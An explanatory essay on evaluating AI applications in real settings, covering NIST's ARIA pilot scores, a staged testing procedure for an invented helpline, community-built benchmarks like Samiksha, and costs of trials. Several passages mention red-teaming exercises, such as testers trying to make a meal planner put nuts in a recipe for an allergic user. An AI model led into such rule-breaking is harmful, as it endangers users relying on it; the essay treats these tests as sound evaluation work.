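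NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent them a short list of fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In what NIST calls field testing, people used them for their own everyday purposes, such as planning a meal. The field testing took place in a test environment, so it was closer to a user study than to a field test as defined here.

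Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. The table gives the risk scores that NIST (2025) published as examples, on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. Each column covers a different application and task, so the columns aren't comparable.

| Test and judge | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
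| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Ordinary use, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary use, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The trip planner looked nearly risk-free on the fixed prompts, but annotators saw more problems when people used it. The meal planner showed more problems on the fixed prompts than when people used it. Its fixed prompts included a nut allergy and coeliac disease, which many ordinary users don't have. For each kind of test involving people, NIST averaged the annotators' and testers' scores. The overall score is the highest (worst) result from the three kinds of test, so good results in two can't offset a bad one in the third.

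Testers of the television guide reported no spoilers and found it fairly accurate, but gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Testing only for spoilers would have missed that people didn't find it very useful.

These scores are illustrations rather than firm results. The trip planner had five fixed prompts and the meal planner had eight. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, does not rank the models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST also decided after the testing which answers would count towards the score, which gives an evaluator some freedom to shape the result, even unintentionally. It plans to decide this before testing in future. The questionnaire asked how likely people were to cook the meal or take the trip, so it recorded intentions, as the Oxford experiment did.

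NIST doesn't use ARIA to certify systems, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so buyers can't look for an ARIA-approved product. Since the pilot, NIST has published guidance to help other organisations design their own tests. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals, and took comments until 6 October. NIST says it released an ARIA planning manual on 18 September.

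### Choosing the next test

Few organisations can afford all five methods. Raman and colleagues propose staged evaluation, a procedure for deciding which one is needed next. Here are its five steps for the fictional maternal-health helpline, again with invented numbers:

1. Compare the benchmark's documentation, such as a BenchmarkCard, with the setting. Midwives wrote the charity's benchmark questions and included all the facts, but callers will speak and leave things out.
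2. Collect data on the task assumptions. The charity records conversations between the assistant and 200 women who have agreed to help.
3. Score the model on these data and improve it if the drop is too large. The model scored 95% on the benchmark, but midwives approve of its advice in only 78% of the conversations. The charity makes the assistant ask more questions, and in new conversations the figure rises to 90%.
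4. Rank the outcome assumptions, using earlier research where it exists. The most important is that callers will go to hospital when the assistant tells them to. The only relevant study is about advice from nurses.
5. Test the most important outcome assumptions with a behavioural study or a randomised trial. If few callers go, the charity can have a nurse ring them back, and then test again.

Raman and colleagues compare this to the phases of a drug trial. The main advantage is that if a model fails at step 3, the charity has spent little on it and no caller has relied on it.

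Step 3 requires someone to decide whether the remaining drop is small enough. Raman and colleagues leave this decision to practitioners, who may already have promised their funders a launch date. Setting the limit before seeing the results would be safer.

They also answer the objection that all this costs too much, saying that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from the setting. A few samples are enough to reveal a large drop in performance. But in a test of 50 conversations, a model that gives good advice 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91%. If one caller in 100 has heavy bleeding, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 conversations will include such a caller. The charity would have to seek out these callers or ask midwives to play them.

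### Effects that take time

Some consequences appear only after prolonged use. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues divide the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs, such as the helpline's advice. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, for example if women gradually stop asking the village midwife because the assistant is easier to reach. Third-order effects are broader changes in society, for example if the government then hires fewer midwives.

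Benchmarks measure only a system's immediate outputs. To study the longer-term effects of its use, Schwartz and colleagues want people to use a system repeatedly over days or weeks, while researchers keep logs and ask what the users did afterwards. Researchers would randomly assign people to different versions without telling them which they had. They would also use red teaming, which can find failures, and ordinary use would then show whether those failures are common or rare.

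Almost nobody is set up to do such work, so Schwartz and colleagues propose testing hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society. Organisations would submit questions, members of the public would enrol as testers, and independent specialists would run the tests. ARIA is probably the closest thing to such a hub so far, and its pilot plan also lists Reva Schwartz as first author.

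Schwartz and colleagues argue for building hubs but have no results yet to show that hubs lead to better decisions about AI. They accept that this kind of research is slower and more expensive than benchmarking. They also caution that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal how AI affects democracy or the workforce. A hub could find out within a few months whether women rely too much on a helpline, but not how that reliance affects midwifery over ten years.

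### Who speaks for a community?

The health pilot for Samiksha shows how narrow a "community" can be. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 data workers, five for each of three languages. They were aged 19 to 36, and 14 were undergraduates or graduates. Each wrote about 50 questions, on subjects including caring for elderly relatives. A 70-year-old woman would probably ask different questions about her medicines than her granddaughter would ask on her behalf. The team say they are recruiting a wider range of people as the project grows.

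They also consulted five civil-society organisations, each represented by someone such as a director or head of product. These representatives hear from far more users than any one data worker does, but they also have their own priorities. Four of the five organisations already ran chatbots, so the representatives were well placed to say what a health chatbot should do but less likely to say that a village needs a nurse instead.

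That kind of objection can be the most important one. In Amsterdam, the council representing benefit recipients wanted the city to drop its fraud model rather than improve it. An evaluation in which people only rate answers can't record that objection. Schwartz and colleagues point to a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which sets out levels of involvement from informing people to giving them power over decisions, and recommends more involvement where a project could do more harm.

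How closely testers need to resemble typical users depends on the purpose of the test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA's public red-teaming exercise, which was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference. Skilled volunteers aren't typical users, but if one of them gets a meal planner to put nuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy, the fault is real, even though the volunteers' success rate can't show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

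Representativeness matters more for ratings, because the average depends on who took part. Publishing the ratings by group would let a charity that mainly serves farmers use the farmers' average, provided enough farmers gave ratings.

### The next site and the next model

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* calls Samiksha's approach replicable. The procedure may well be, since a group in Nigeria could interview local organisations and pay people to write questions in Igbo. But the group would have to collect its own questions and ratings, because Indian users' opinions are a poor guide to what Nigerians need.

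Results can fail to transfer even between similar projects. An AI adviser improved clinicians' notes in Nairobi, while a comparable one did little for health workers in Kano. Raman and colleagues suggest a public database of trials and the assumptions each one tested, modelled on clinical trial registers. The helpline charity could then look up whether anyone had measured how often callers follow a chatbot's advice, and how similar those callers were to its own.

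Whether a result still holds for newer models depends on whether it describes the model or the people using it. GPT-5's wordiness in Indian languages could disappear in its successors. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms through several generations of models. How well people choose between a chatbot's suggestions depends on both, because a new model might present the suggestions more clearly.

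An organisation can also reuse part of what it has collected when it tests a new model. The first messages from the helpline's 200 volunteers would still be realistic openings, but their later messages would not be realistic because the women were replying to the old model.

### What it costs and how long it takes

Paying people to write questions and give ratings can be inexpensive, at least in India. Workers in the Samiksha pilot earned 10 rupees per question and 20 rupees per rating. If those rates had applied to the full project, its 23,785 questions and 150,000 human judgements would have cost about 3.2 million rupees, or $36,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar. This excludes the civil-society organisations' unpaid time, as well as the researchers, coordinators, training and checking, which may well have cost more.

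Once the questions exist, testing another model costs much less. Most models in Samiksha received about 1,000 single ratings each, which would cost roughly $220 at the same rate. A project could afford that for every major release. But 1,000 ratings spread over 11 languages and four subjects is about 23 for each combination, too few for a legal charity in Assam to decide which model to use.

Trials can be slow because they need many participants. Suppose 60% of the helpline's callers already make the right choice about when to seek care. A trial would need about 350 callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%, and nearly 1,500 in each to have the same chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. Recruiting and following up that many callers could take longer than the time between two releases of the same model.

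Trials can't keep pace with individual models, but the charity doesn't have to follow every release. It could keep the version it tested for as long as the supplier offers it, or download a model's weights and run it on its own computers, where nobody can withdraw it. When it changes models, it could repeat step 3 of the staged procedure and run another trial only if the new assistant behaves differently in ways that could affect callers' decisions. The risk is that the charity may not recognise which differences matter.

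### The argument for a common yardstick

Standard benchmarks let anyone put the same questions to every model on the day it comes out, an advantage local tests can't match. If a bank in Kenya and a hospital in Peru each write their own tests, nobody can combine the results to say which model is better, and a vendor can advertise whichever test it did best on. Losing standard benchmarks would hurt small organisations most, since they can't afford to test a dozen models themselves and depend on public scores to draw up a shortlist.

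Raman and colleagues consider a version of this argument, that benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning and should serve healthcare too. They reply that a test can closely resemble the real task in fields such as coding, but that results in healthcare depend on how patients behave, which differs between places and changes over time. This is a good reason to do more than benchmark, but not to drop benchmarks, which Raman and colleagues themselves call necessary.

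Scores from a common test are also less comparable across languages than they seem. Samiksha used the same four measures in every language, but the gap between the best and worst models was 0.73 points in Assamese and 0.17 in Kannada. The models may really differ more in Assamese, or the Assamese raters may have used more of the scale. Bhat and colleagues think the Kannada result needs further investigation. So a shared scale is most useful for comparing models that the same people have judged in the same language.

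Public questions can also end up in a model's training data. Schwartz and colleagues expect this to affect tests with live users less, because nobody can predict what thousands of people will type. Samiksha's researchers protected their questions by favouring models they could run themselves, with GPT-5 as the exception. This left out most of the leading commercial models, which many Indian organisations would want to compare.

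Both sides could accept using standard benchmarks to eliminate weak models and local tests to choose among the rest. This works only if the benchmarks don't eliminate the model that would have suited local users best, so an organisation should set a lenient threshold at the first stage. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use benchmarks, recommends that benchmark developers design for particular uses, consult experts in the relevant field and explain how people should and shouldn't interpret the scores.

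Local tests can also improve shared benchmarks. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias in nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced useful data for building new benchmarks, so later models can be tested for faults that testers found in one country.
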